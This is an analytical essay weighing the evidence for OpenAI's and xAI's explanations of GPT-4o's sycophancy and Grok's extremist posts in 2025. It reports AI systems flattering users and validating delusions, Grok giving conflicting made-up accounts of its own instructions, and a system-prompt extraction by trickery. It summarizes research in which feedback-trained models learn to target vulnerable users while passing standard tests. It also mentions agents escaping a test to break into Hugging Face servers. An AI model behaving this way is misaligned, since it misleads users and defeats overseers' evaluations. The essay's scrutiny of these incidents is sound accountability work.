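Detail is useful when it leads to predictions that could fail. For example, xAI gave an exact start time for its July code update. If the update was the whole cause, no similar replies should have appeared before then. Suppose a search of saved posts would always find no earlier examples if xAI was right, and would find none a quarter of the time if xAI was wrong. Finding none would then give a likelihood ratio of 4, raising a 50% belief in xAI's explanation to 80%. One reliably dated earlier example would refute the claim that the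 update was the whole cause. Until somebody has done the search, the exact time should add little to belief in the explanation.

OpenAI blames several changes "when combined", which leaves outsiders less to test. If researchers trained another model on thumbs-up ratings and it didn't become more flattering, OpenAI could reply that the rating signal did damage only alongside the other changes. That may well be true, but when an explanation fits almost any result, a result that agrees with it is only weak evidence for it.

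A company that explains an incident quickly has had less time to agree on a convenient story, but also less time to investigate. Haste weakens some claims more than others. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that when Anthropic revised its July 2026 explanation of three security incidents in September, it changed its view of why its models had acted as they did but not of what had carried out the attacks. The study also rates the evidence on these two questions separately. For three incidents in OpenAI's training, it rates the evidence about what was responsible as high in every case, but the evidence about why it happened as low in two cases and medium in the third.

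In May 2025, less than two days after Grok's prompt was edited, xAI announced that it had completed "a thorough investigation". xAI could easily have found the edit in a log in that time, but it had little time to establish whether anyone had asked for it.

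## Whether surviving records support the two companies' accounts

Some evidence outlasted the faulty versions of GPT-4o and Grok. Users saved replies and extracted prompts, xAI published a history of its own prompts, and OpenAI employees talked to reporters. A root-cause account makes claims about conduct, change, mechanism, authorization and remedy, and most of these records can test only one or two of the five.

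### The leaked GPT-4o prompts

The first explanation from inside OpenAI was that the system prompt was at fault. After the company edited that prompt on the night of April 27, 2025, its model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and that OpenAI had "found an antidote".

Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, asked whether anyone had copies of the prompt from before and after the edit. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had both, and Fortune (2025) reported that he said he had tricked the model into revealing its prompt. The older copy instructed ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The newer one replaced this with "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

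The copies of the prompt are good evidence of what OpenAI changed that night. A model can invent a prompt when asked for one, but OpenAI later denied that the "vibe" line had caused the problem, which implies that the line was real.

The copies are much weaker evidence about the mechanism. On April 30, Willison decided to believe that removing the line was part of the fix, since OpenAI hadn't denied it. He later added a correction to his comparison. OpenAI had said that the line was not the cause, and other observers had reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. If those observers were right, the line alone cannot explain why the flattery increased in late April. It could still have contributed, because an instruction to match the user's mood might do much more harm in a version of the model that training had made more sycophantic.

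McLaughlin may also have meant a different line. Pliny's older copy of the prompt comes from the faulty version, so comparing it with the newer one shows only what OpenAI changed to repair the model. To find out whether the update also changed the prompt, someone would need a copy from before April 24.

McLaughlin's explanation and OpenAI's later emphasis on training don't have to conflict. OpenAI's first post proposed refining its "core training techniques and system prompts". By May 2, OpenAI was describing the prompt edit as a quick way to reduce the harm before the full rollback. Joanne Jang, its head of model behavior, said in a Reddit question session reported by VentureBeat that system prompts were too blunt a tool to reliably control something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI also began replacing the weights the day after it edited the prompt, which it would have had little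 reason to do if the edit had been enough. Training probably caused most of the misbehavior, and McLaughlin's post, written the morning after a hurried repair, is not strong evidence against this.

Saved replies could show how much the prompt edit helped. For some hours between Sunday night and the start of the rollback on Monday, ChatGPT used the new prompt with the faulty weights. If replies from those hours were much less flattering than Saturday's, the edit worked. But that would not prove that the old prompt had caused the flattery, because a prompt that forbids flattery can suppress a habit that came from training.

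### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They reported that the company's engineers had built many candidates for the April update, each trained slightly differently. OpenAI picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, then tested them on some users. The version those users liked best was called HH inside the company.

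The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, then tested HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with extravagant language. OpenAI released HH anyway on April 25.

The Times's reporting supports OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers, but suggests the admission was incomplete. OpenAI wrote in its May 2 post that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and according to the article this happened before the release. OpenAI's sentence could still be literally true if the team never used the word in a formal test report. Even so, the warning was more specific than readers of the post would have guessed. This matters most for the claim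 about authorization, because it affects what the people who approved the update, HH, could have known.

The Times also reported that on Monday, April 28, OpenAI staff examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges that users liked. This conclusion fits OpenAI's published explanation but is simpler and more definite. Four days later, the company still called its view an "early assessment" and listed memory and fresher data among the possible contributors.

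The article does not explain how staff reached their conclusion. Retraining a model without the liked exchanges would probably have taken longer than a day, so they may have reasoned from the training recipe and the test results. The people in the war room presumably also informed the May 2 post, so both accounts would draw on the same internal investigation. The agreement between the article and the post is good evidence that OpenAI published roughly what its staff believed, but adds little evidence that the staff were right.

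The rejected candidates could be more useful. If OpenAI kept them, it could run the same sycophancy test on each and see whether the ones trained more heavily on exchanges that users liked flattered people more. Their training recipes probably differed in several ways, so the comparison would be messier than a proper ablation, but OpenAI would already have done much of the expensive training.

### Which version OpenAI restored

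According to the Times, OpenAI went back to a version called GG, which it had released in late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead identifies the restored version as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, the snapshot from November 2024. OpenAI's post mentions only "the previous GPT‑4o version".

GG is much more likely. OpenAI had updated the model in ChatGPT on March 27, so by April the November snapshot was no longer the previous version. It was, however, the most recent GPT-4o snapshot with a date in its name, which may be how it got into the article. Because the November snapshot is still available, a researcher relying on the article could use it to represent ChatGPT after the rollback, and would then be testing a model that OpenAI had replaced before the incident began.

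Which version OpenAI restored also matters for its claim that the rollback fixed the problem. OpenAI wrote that users now had a version with "more balanced responses". The Times described the restored version, GG, as sycophantic too, and counted it among "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too flattering. OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep its improvements in math, science and coding. Altman had also been getting strange emails since March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

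The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* likewise reports that the March version had problems with sycophancy, but it is summarizing the Times, so it is not a second source. Nobody outside the company has a score for either version. The evidence best fits a rollback that removed what HH had added and left a model that still flattered people too much.

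### Saved and deleted Grok replies

Grok's conduct is easier to document than ChatGPT's because Grok answers people in public. The Decoder reported that Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the Times, was the first to document the "white genocide" replies, on May 14. That day, CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reported that CNBC journalists had gotten the same kind of reply using several X accounts.

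CNBC's test is better evidence than screenshots, because people can forge screenshots, and a genuine one might reflect something unusual about a single user's account. Reporters can rule out both possibilities by asking the questions themselves from several accounts. The test doesn't show how often Grok behaved this way across X, because the reporters tried only a few questions and other users mostly shared the strangest answers.

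By Thursday morning Grok was giving CNBC a different answer, and The Decoder found in a May 21 update that it was relying on mainstream academic sources about both South Africa and the Holocaust. These checks support xAI's claim that it had reversed the edit, but only for the questions people asked.

Many of the original replies are gone. The Decoder reported that X appeared to have systematically deleted the May replies. In July, xAI said it was removing offensive posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reported that some were gone but others were still accessible.

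xAI had good reason to take down posts that praised Hitler. But a deleted reply can also take with it the best evidence about why Grok wrote it. xAI's explanation for July was that old instructions had made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was answering. To test this, an investigator needs the whole thread above each reply, and a screenshot often shows only the reply itself. The Decoder noted that some of the antisemitic comments seemed to appear without any clear prompting. If the full threads contained nothing hateful, xAI's explanation would not work for those replies. The company could have hidden the posts from the public and kept complete copies for researchers.

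### What Grok said about its own instructions

Reporters and users also asked Grok why it was behaving strangely, and it gave several answers. In one of the most quoted, which sounds like a confession, Grok said its makers had told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*).

| When | Grok's explanation | Reported by |
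|---|---|---|
| May 14 | It had apparently received an instruction, and Musk's influence was the likely source | CNBC |
| May 15 | Nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas | CNBC |
| After xAI's statement | A "rogue employee" had changed its prompts | CNN |
| Later, when CNN asked | The rogue employee again, but perhaps also discussions on X or its training data | CNN |
| July 8 | Musk's "recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters" | The Decoder |
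| July 8, about 6 PM Eastern | The fault lay with "an earlier model iteration" | PolitiFact |

A language model produces an answer that fits the text it is given. That text includes its system prompt, so the model can sometimes copy the prompt accurately. But the text does not normally show who changed the prompt or why, so Grok's answers to those questions depend on whatever else it can find.

In May, Grok found other people's suspicions about Musk's role. CNBC noted that Grok's answer on Wednesday referred to posts by X users and to news reports about its behavior. Grok would probably have given much the same answer if those suspicions had been wrong, so the answer is very weak evidence about his role. After xAI posted its explanation, Grok began repeating a more colorful version of that instead.

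The press sometimes made the confusion worse. Fortune reported that Grok had admitted following orders from xAI, while Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported only Grok's denial. CNN attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI, although its report quotes only Grok using it.

In July, Grok's remark about an earlier model also conflicted with xAI's explanation. PolitiFact recorded the remark on the evening of July 8, and three days later xAI wrote that the cause was unrelated to the underlying language model.

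In a smaller case from the same week, Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok, told a user that it could not show its system prompt. When the user asked whether it had explicit instructions not to reveal the prompt, it answered yes. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, first treated this as a possible retreat from xAI's openness. He then saw a screenshot suggesting that the website was failing to display the prompt because it contained formatting tags. Grok had apparently answered yes because the question was leading. Willison added that Grok 4 Heavy might also be finding ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search, so even a prompt it printed in full might not be its own.

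Extracted prompts are more trustworthy when different people get the same wording in separate conversations, or when the company confirms it. The Decoder reproduced what it labeled as Grok's temporary system prompt in May, "according to Grok". The text broadly matches xAI's statement that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but xAI has not published the edit, so the exact wording is unconfirmed.

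### The gap in xAI's prompt history

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub in mid-May 2025. GitHub records when someone alters a file and what they change, so the collection should be ideal for testing claims about changes to Grok's prompt.

On July 10, Willison used it to look for the cause of the "MechaHitler" posts. He suspected two published instructions to Grok, one to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and the new one about politically incorrect claims. xAI had removed the second on the evening of July 8.

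xAI then published its own explanation, which blamed three other lines. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Willison searched the published history and could not find that line in any earlier version.

According to xAI, Grok had been following instructions that were not in the public record. Anyone who relied on that record during the incident, as Willison did on July 10, was therefore studying the wrong prompt.

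The line's absence from the public history does little to show whether xAI's explanation is true, because the line would probably be missing either way. xAI said that a code update had brought back old instructions. If the company had stopped using those instructions before mid-May, they would have been gone before the public history began. If it was still using them after mid-May, the history was incomplete even before the July update. If xAI made the line up afterward, the line would also be missing.

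A reliably dated copy of the prompt from early 2025 could help more, because finding the three lines in it would confirm that they were old. Users were extracting Grok's instructions well before xAI published them, so one may exist. It would have to come from the bot that replies on X, because xAI gives its products different prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed separate prompts for that bot, Grok 3, Grok 4 and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI adds to requests made through its API.

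Willison found that xAI was updating the collection by hand and recommended that it publish new prompts automatically. Automatic publishing would prevent missed updates due to forgetfulness, but it might not have revealed the July fault. If old code inserted the three lines after the official prompt was loaded, an automatic copy of that prompt would have omitted them. A better record would contain the complete text that reached the model, with users' names and private details removed.

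xAI's later choices offer slight support for its account. The Decoder reported that after the posts the company had removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, but that Grok 4's prompt contained a similar one. If xAI had privately believed that this permission caused the posts, leaving it in a newer and more prominent model would have been reckless. That isn't impossible, given the company's record, and Grok 4 may have responded to the line differently.

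The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt, because a small edit cannot push other companies' models into Nazism. He thought Grok's weights were part of the problem whatever the prompt contained, so even a complete prompt history would not resolve his objection.

Reporters could still test the prompts that xAI published. The Decoder described how the Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using prompts from different dates. Grok avoided saying whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May 16 prompt, but took a position when given a later one from July. The comparison is direct evidence of how xAI's edits changed Grok's politics, but it covers only published prompts, and the model tested may have differed from the one answering people on X at the time.

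### What the GrokSet dataset can test

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) also collects Grok's replies, on a much larger scale, with almost 1.1 million posts from 182,707 public conversations involving the bot. The data runs from March to early October 2025, so it includes the May and July incidents but not the one in February.

The dataset covers July more thinly than May. The researchers gathered up to 300 conversations from each six-hour period in most months, but cut this to about 150 in July while they adjusted their software. xAI said its faulty update was live for 16 hours. At July's rate, the dataset would contain only about 400 conversations from the time when Grok was praising Hitler.

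The public version of GrokSet contains the posts' identification numbers instead of their text. Readers have to retrieve the posts from X, and can't get any that have since been deleted. Migliarini and colleagues chose this format to protect users' privacy, but the most offensive replies are among the most likely to be missing as a result. They also warn that moderators may have removed the worst cases before the team collected the data.

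In one study of Grok's replies, an automated classifier flagged 366 as toxic, about 0.09% of the total, and put none of them in its category for attacks on people's identity. Yet reporters saved several antisemitic replies from July 8. Some may have disappeared before the researchers could collect them, others may have fallen outside the sample, and the classifier may have missed praise of Hitler that contained no slurs. The lack of identity attacks in the results is therefore no reason to doubt the saved replies.

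GrokSet is more informative about xAI's proposed mechanism. The researchers read the flagged replies and found that Grok typically became abusive after a user asked it to play a character or was abusive first. The second pattern closely resembles xAI's explanation for July, that Grok copied the tone of other people's posts.

Grok was already insulting people months before the July update. In one reply in the dataset, it calls somebody a "dipshit" and gives the day's date as March 17. If Grok was copying a user's tone then too, the old instructions may still have been in normal use, which would fit xAI's claim that they were old. Or Grok may have copied people's tone without those instructions, in which case the July update would explain less than xAI said. Swearing at someone is also very different from praising Hitler, so the similarity is only weak evidence.

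Someone could also search GrokSet for similar antisemitic replies from before the July update, since such replies would contradict xAI's timeline. Finding none would do little to support the timeline, given the thin sample and the deletions.

### How far to trust staff testimony

Employees can know things that aren't in any saved reply or prompt, especially who approved a change. Their testimony is most reliable when they describe what they saw or did themselves.

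The Times has good sources for two of its claims about HH. A member of the Model Behavior team described the team's own warning, and four employees said test users had been more likely to return to HH daily. The war-room conclusion about liked exchanges is less well documented, because the Times does not say how many people reported it or whether they had worked on the analysis.

The four employees who described the test results may all have seen the same chart. Their matching accounts make it less likely that somebody misremembered or invented the result, but if the chart was wrong, all four accounts could be wrong too. For the same reason, the 40 interviews are not 40 independent pieces of evidence for OpenAI's explanation of the flattery.

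The witnesses also had different interests. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, which gave them a reason to keep their accounts close to the company's. Others insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs. They could speak more freely, but readers cannot judge their motives or hold them responsible for mistakes. A witness whose warning the company ignored might also want the public to know how clear it had been.

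Outsiders have much less testimony about Grok. Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder, publicly blamed an employee for the February edit and said that Musk had not been involved. He was well placed to know, but he was defending his own company. He also posted that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them, but later deleted the post, which survives in a screenshot. After the May edit, CNN asked whether xAI had suspended or fired the employee and got no response. xAI has not identified a witness to that edit, so the claim that it was unauthorized still rests on the company's word.

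A dispute at OpenAI may make employees of AI companies more reluctant to talk. On October 8, 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published a four-page letter about the dispute. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

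*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports each researcher's account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

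OpenAI disputes this. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. The researchers deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The company may have reasons it cannot properly publish, and the researchers want to clear their names.

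The dispute may discourage more witnesses from coming forward, although it has no direct bearing on GPT-4o and the Times published its investigation almost a year earlier. The letter says that OpenAI's communications about the firings have made current employees "afraid to speak". Even if OpenAI acted fairly, employees who don't know the details may decide that contact with outsiders is too risky. Their silence would then be weaker evidence for the company's account of the April update, since someone who knew of an error might not report it.

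Written records would avoid much of this difficulty. The messages in Model Behavior's Slack channel would be dated and would show how clearly the team had warned about sycophancy before the release. Nobody would have to remember the warnings accurately or risk their job by describing them.

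## What experiments on other models can show

Slack messages could show what OpenAI's staff knew about GPT-4o before its release, but not why the model flattered people. Outsiders cannot experiment on the versions that OpenAI and xAI withdrew, but they can train another model with a similar reward or give it a similar prompt, and see whether it misbehaves in the same way.

### Possible, usual and actual causes

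Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is quitting his job to sell hand-painted bricks. It replies, "This is brilliant. Most people never find your kind of courage." It flatters him because the company trained the model on users' approval. A second company's chatbot, whose training was fine, gives him the same reply because its system prompt includes the line "match the user's enthusiasm".

A researcher then trains a third model on users' approval, and it calls the bricks brilliant too. This shows that approval training can produce such a reply. To find out whether it usually does, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment with other models, ratings and training methods. Even if every repetition produced the same kind of reply, the results would not show what had gone wrong at the second company.

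Telling the two causes apart requires evidence that would differ between them. If the man described his plan gloomily, the chatbot with the faulty prompt would have no enthusiasm to match, but the one trained on approval might still flatter him. Deleting the line from the prompt would fix only the second company's chatbot.

Real replies can be just as hard to tell apart. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text was 57.8% accurate, whereas the model's internal activity separated the three kinds perfectly from layer 14 onward. An investigator who has only screenshots faces a similar problem, although the study compared kinds of sycophancy rather than causes in training.

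### Training models on approval

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human approval well before the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, which scored replies by how much people would probably like them. The researchers had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But this kind of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

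So the same preference model was associated with less sycophancy in one setting and more in another. Sharma and colleagues also found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed to it.

A later experiment came much closer to what OpenAI described. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies as those users would. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and gave the model good ratings when it encouraged them.

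The original model rarely did so, but within a few rounds it was encouraging them. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, also became much more harmful. In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This experiment predates the GPT-4o incident by about six months, so nobody designed it to fit OpenAI's explanation. It is good evidence that training on user feedback can produce extreme flattery. It also helps explain OpenAI's reassuring test results, because the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, with no difference when 2% of users rewarded harm.

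OpenAI, however, said it had added user feedback to other rewards. The closest test by Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, it did not reduce the harmful behavior much. This suggests that a lot of good feedback does not necessarily cancel out a little bad feedback, but mixing training data is different from combining rewards. A bigger weakness is that the researchers set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would do so.

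### Why the same reward can have different effects

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a mathematical account of when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. In a simplified version, a model can either agree with a user's false belief or correct it, every agreeing reply gets the same reward, and so does every correction. Then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(*b* × *g*)

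Here *e* is about 2.718, *b* is how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards, and *g* is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

A model that agrees 20% of the time has odds of agreeing of 0.25. If *b* is 4 and *g* is 0.5, training multiplies those odds by about 7.4, so the model then agrees 65% of the time. If *g* is −0.5 instead, the same amount of training reduces agreement to about 3%. If *g* is 0.5 but the model originally agreed 1% of the time, training raises agreement to only 7%. An outsider who trains a model with a different starting point on OpenAI's reward could therefore get a much smaller effect than OpenAI did.

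The study then tested whether real reward models favor agreement or correction. For many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections per question and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies got the higher average reward. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The effect of a user-feedback reward on GPT-4o would likewise have depended on what people asked.

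The study also conjectures that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a question also rates the answer, as John Schulman had suspected. This conjecture is especially relevant to thumbs-up ratings. Researchers could test it fairly easily by having some people rate answers to their own questions and others rate answers to strangers' questions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward directly. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, another small Meta model, using an AI judge that scored its replies against a written rubric. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge score flattery higher. For each value, they trained one model with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. The supportiveness rubric, for example, penalized replies that "challenge the user's position".

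After 1,000 training steps, the models with the emphasized values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% for those with the opposite rubrics and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. The gap between the paired models grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end, and all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. With 20 values chosen at random, some differences were in one direction and some in the other.

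The steady growth is good evidence that the rubrics caused the difference. But the effect was small, even though the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. Users of this model might not have noticed the difference. None of these studies combined a main reward with thumbs-up ratings from real users, so none reproduces the training that OpenAI described.

### Whether preference training is the usual cause

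Some evidence suggests that most sycophancy comes from earlier training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, three open models whose developers had published checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on each model before and after its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

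That stage increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every comparison, the model already had at least 92% of its later score before the stage began. The largest increase after that point came from a different method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers whose correctness a program can check. During that training, OLMo's score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

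Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. They found that models rarely abandoned a stated answer under pressure before being trained as assistants, but every checkpoint after that training did so to some extent. Yang and colleagues, however, recorded high rates of a similar behavior even before assistant training. The two studies measured it differently, and Yang and colleagues had to filter out many incoherent replies from the checkpoints without assistant training.

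Neither study contradicts OpenAI. They examined the origin of sycophancy in general, whereas OpenAI was explaining an increase in a model that already flattered people. The open models' preference data also didn't come from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up ratings. But the results weaken one argument for OpenAI's account, that preference training usually causes sycophancy and therefore probably caused the increase in April 2025.

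### Experiments on prompts

Prompts are much easier to test than rewards because nobody has to retrain a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4, a one-paragraph profile of the user in the system prompt, then had the user make a claim that didn't deserve agreement. A profile that matched the user increased wrongful agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The effect fell to 3.9 points when a long conversation about math, science and programming came between the profile and the claim.

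All 14 models became more agreeable when given a matching profile, which supports OpenAI's statement that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The effect may even be broader than OpenAI found. But the profiles were synthetic, and ChatGPT's memory may have given GPT-4o less information or put it in a different place.

The effect ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini, so the same kind of text can be almost harmless with one set of weights and seriously harmful with another. This makes it harder to separate the role of the instructions from that of the weights, which xAI did when it explained Grok's July 2025 posts.

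None of these experiments reproduces either Grok incident, because none used the three lines that xAI blamed or the May edit that it never published. The New York Times's comparison of Grok's published prompts does not reproduce either incident, and xAI gave no results from its own ablations.

An outsider could test the three July lines on Grok 2, whose weights xAI has published. They could write eight prompts, one for each combination of the lines, and run each prompt many times in reply to both hateful and ordinary threads. xAI said the lines had made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was answering, so they should do much more harm in reply to hateful threads. If Grok 2 praised Hitler just as often in reply to ordinary ones, copying tone would be a poor explanation for its behavior.

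Running the same prompts on other companies' models would test Ian Bicking's objection that a small edit cannot turn a normal model into a Nazi. If only Grok 2 produced extremist posts, its weights would probably be part of the problem. But if Grok 2 produced none, xAI's explanation could still be right, because the bot on X was using a different model by July 2025.

### Tests of the restored ChatGPT

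Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, published tests of ChatGPT on May 8, 2025, after the rollback. In his introduction to *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), he asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them before the release, and whether the company had solved the problem.

Tests of the restored version can help answer the question about the remedy. If a researcher finds that it flatters people in 30% of replies, users still have a problem, whatever OpenAI has announced. But the restored version contains none of the changes from the April update, so it would flatter people equally often whether the added reward, the memory change or something else had caused the trouble. In the terms used for company statements, a result of either 30% or 0% therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any claim about which April change was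 responsible.

Such tests also cannot show how the faulty version would have scored. Measuring how much the rollback helped requires answers to the same questions from before and after it. CNN (2025) reported that one of its journalists asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether she was a god, and it replied that there is no evidence that any human is a literal deity. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is a single reply, and CNN had no answer from the faulty version to compare it with.

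### When a substitute misleads

A researcher who cannot use the original system may choose a substitute because it has nearly the same name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how risky this is. They ran 56 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half in the ChatGPT app and half through the API. OpenAI's documentation presented the API versions as a way to test the models in ChatGPT. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and two research assistants graded every reply.

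GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior (sycophancy, escalation, support for delusions and harmful advice) through the API as in the app. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. But GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. A researcher who used the API to estimate what ChatGPT users saw would have overstated the problem with GPT-4o and understated it with GPT-5.

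The study doesn't establish why the two differed. The cause could have been the app's system prompt or its switching between models, which it was doing by the time of these tests in October 2025. Each condition had just 14 conversations, and the graders agreed only moderately. But GPT-4o's difference was large, and it remained whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results with a benchmark from that August. GPT-4o had changed little, but GPT-5 had gone from about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior to roughly the reverse, while its alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, stayed the same.

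Liu (2026) reports in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* that this problem occurred even with a dated snapshot, which should prevent it. Liu used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to judge the answers of an AI agent, which gradually shifted toward the strategies that GPT-4o preferred. Liu then measured how much practice on one kind of task affected the agent's strategies on another. In May 2026, the measure averaged 1.18 across eight runs, and anything above 0.5 counted as strong. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs.

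The measurements don't establish Liu's conclusion that OpenAI had silently updated the snapshot, which Liu called "the only plausible explanation". Both batches went through an intermediary service called api2d, which could have switched models or failed to return usable judgments. A result of exactly zero in eight runs of a random process also looks more like a malfunction than a change in GPT-4o's preferences. When Liu repeated the test on June 27 with the same snapshot name and a different service, the effect was strong again, at 0.99 in one set of runs and 1.25 in another.

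Liu's study is weak evidence that OpenAI changed a dated model, but much better evidence that researchers should test a substitute more than once and, where possible, connect to the developer directly. Taken separately, the May and June results lead to opposite conclusions.

### A better experiment for GPT-4o

The most informative test outsiders could realistically run would vary the reward and the prompt, separately and together, in an open model. A research group could start from one of the checkpoints that Yang and colleagues used. It would train one version with only a main reward for correctness and helpfulness, and others with a user-feedback reward that made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the total. Several shares are necessary because, as the invented example of mixed rewards suggests, a small share might do nothing and a larger one might reverse the result.

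Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, could supply real votes in place of ChatGPT's ratings. The group would repeat each training run several times, because chance affects the result.

The group would then test every version with three prompts: one with the "vibe" line from ChatGPT's leaked prompt, one with the line against flattery that replaced it, and one with neither. Without the third prompt, the group couldn't tell whether the old line had caused flattery or the new one had suppressed flattery that came from training.

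Testing the changes together matters because OpenAI's explanation depends on combinations. Suppose the model flatters people in 10% of replies with neither change, 25% with the added reward, 15% with the "vibe" line and 60% with both. The reward alone adds 15 points and the line alone adds 5, so if their effects added up, the model would flatter people in 30% of replies with both. The other 30 points come from the combination, and an experiment that tested each change alone would miss them. A fuller test of OpenAI's account would also vary memory and the fresher data, though each addition multiplies the number of combinations to test.

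The group should publish its predictions before it trains anything, including how it will measure flattery and what result would count against each explanation. Otherwise, with so many combinations, it could pick the one that happened to match. The choice of measure matters a lot. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that current research did not evaluate how people perceive it. People who don't know which version wrote a reply should therefore do at least some of the grading.

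Researchers could then use saved ChatGPT replies to compare the experiment with the incident itself. OpenAI changed the weights and the prompt at different times, so replies from four periods roughly match four conditions in the experiment.

| When ChatGPT gave the reply | Weights | Prompt | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Earlier version | "Vibe" line, if observers were right that it was old | Main reward only, old line |
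| April 25 to late on April 27 | April update | "Vibe" line | Added reward, old line |
| Late on April 27 to the start of the rollback | April update | New line against flattery | Added reward, new line |
| After the rollback | Earlier version | Probably the new line | Main reward only, new line |

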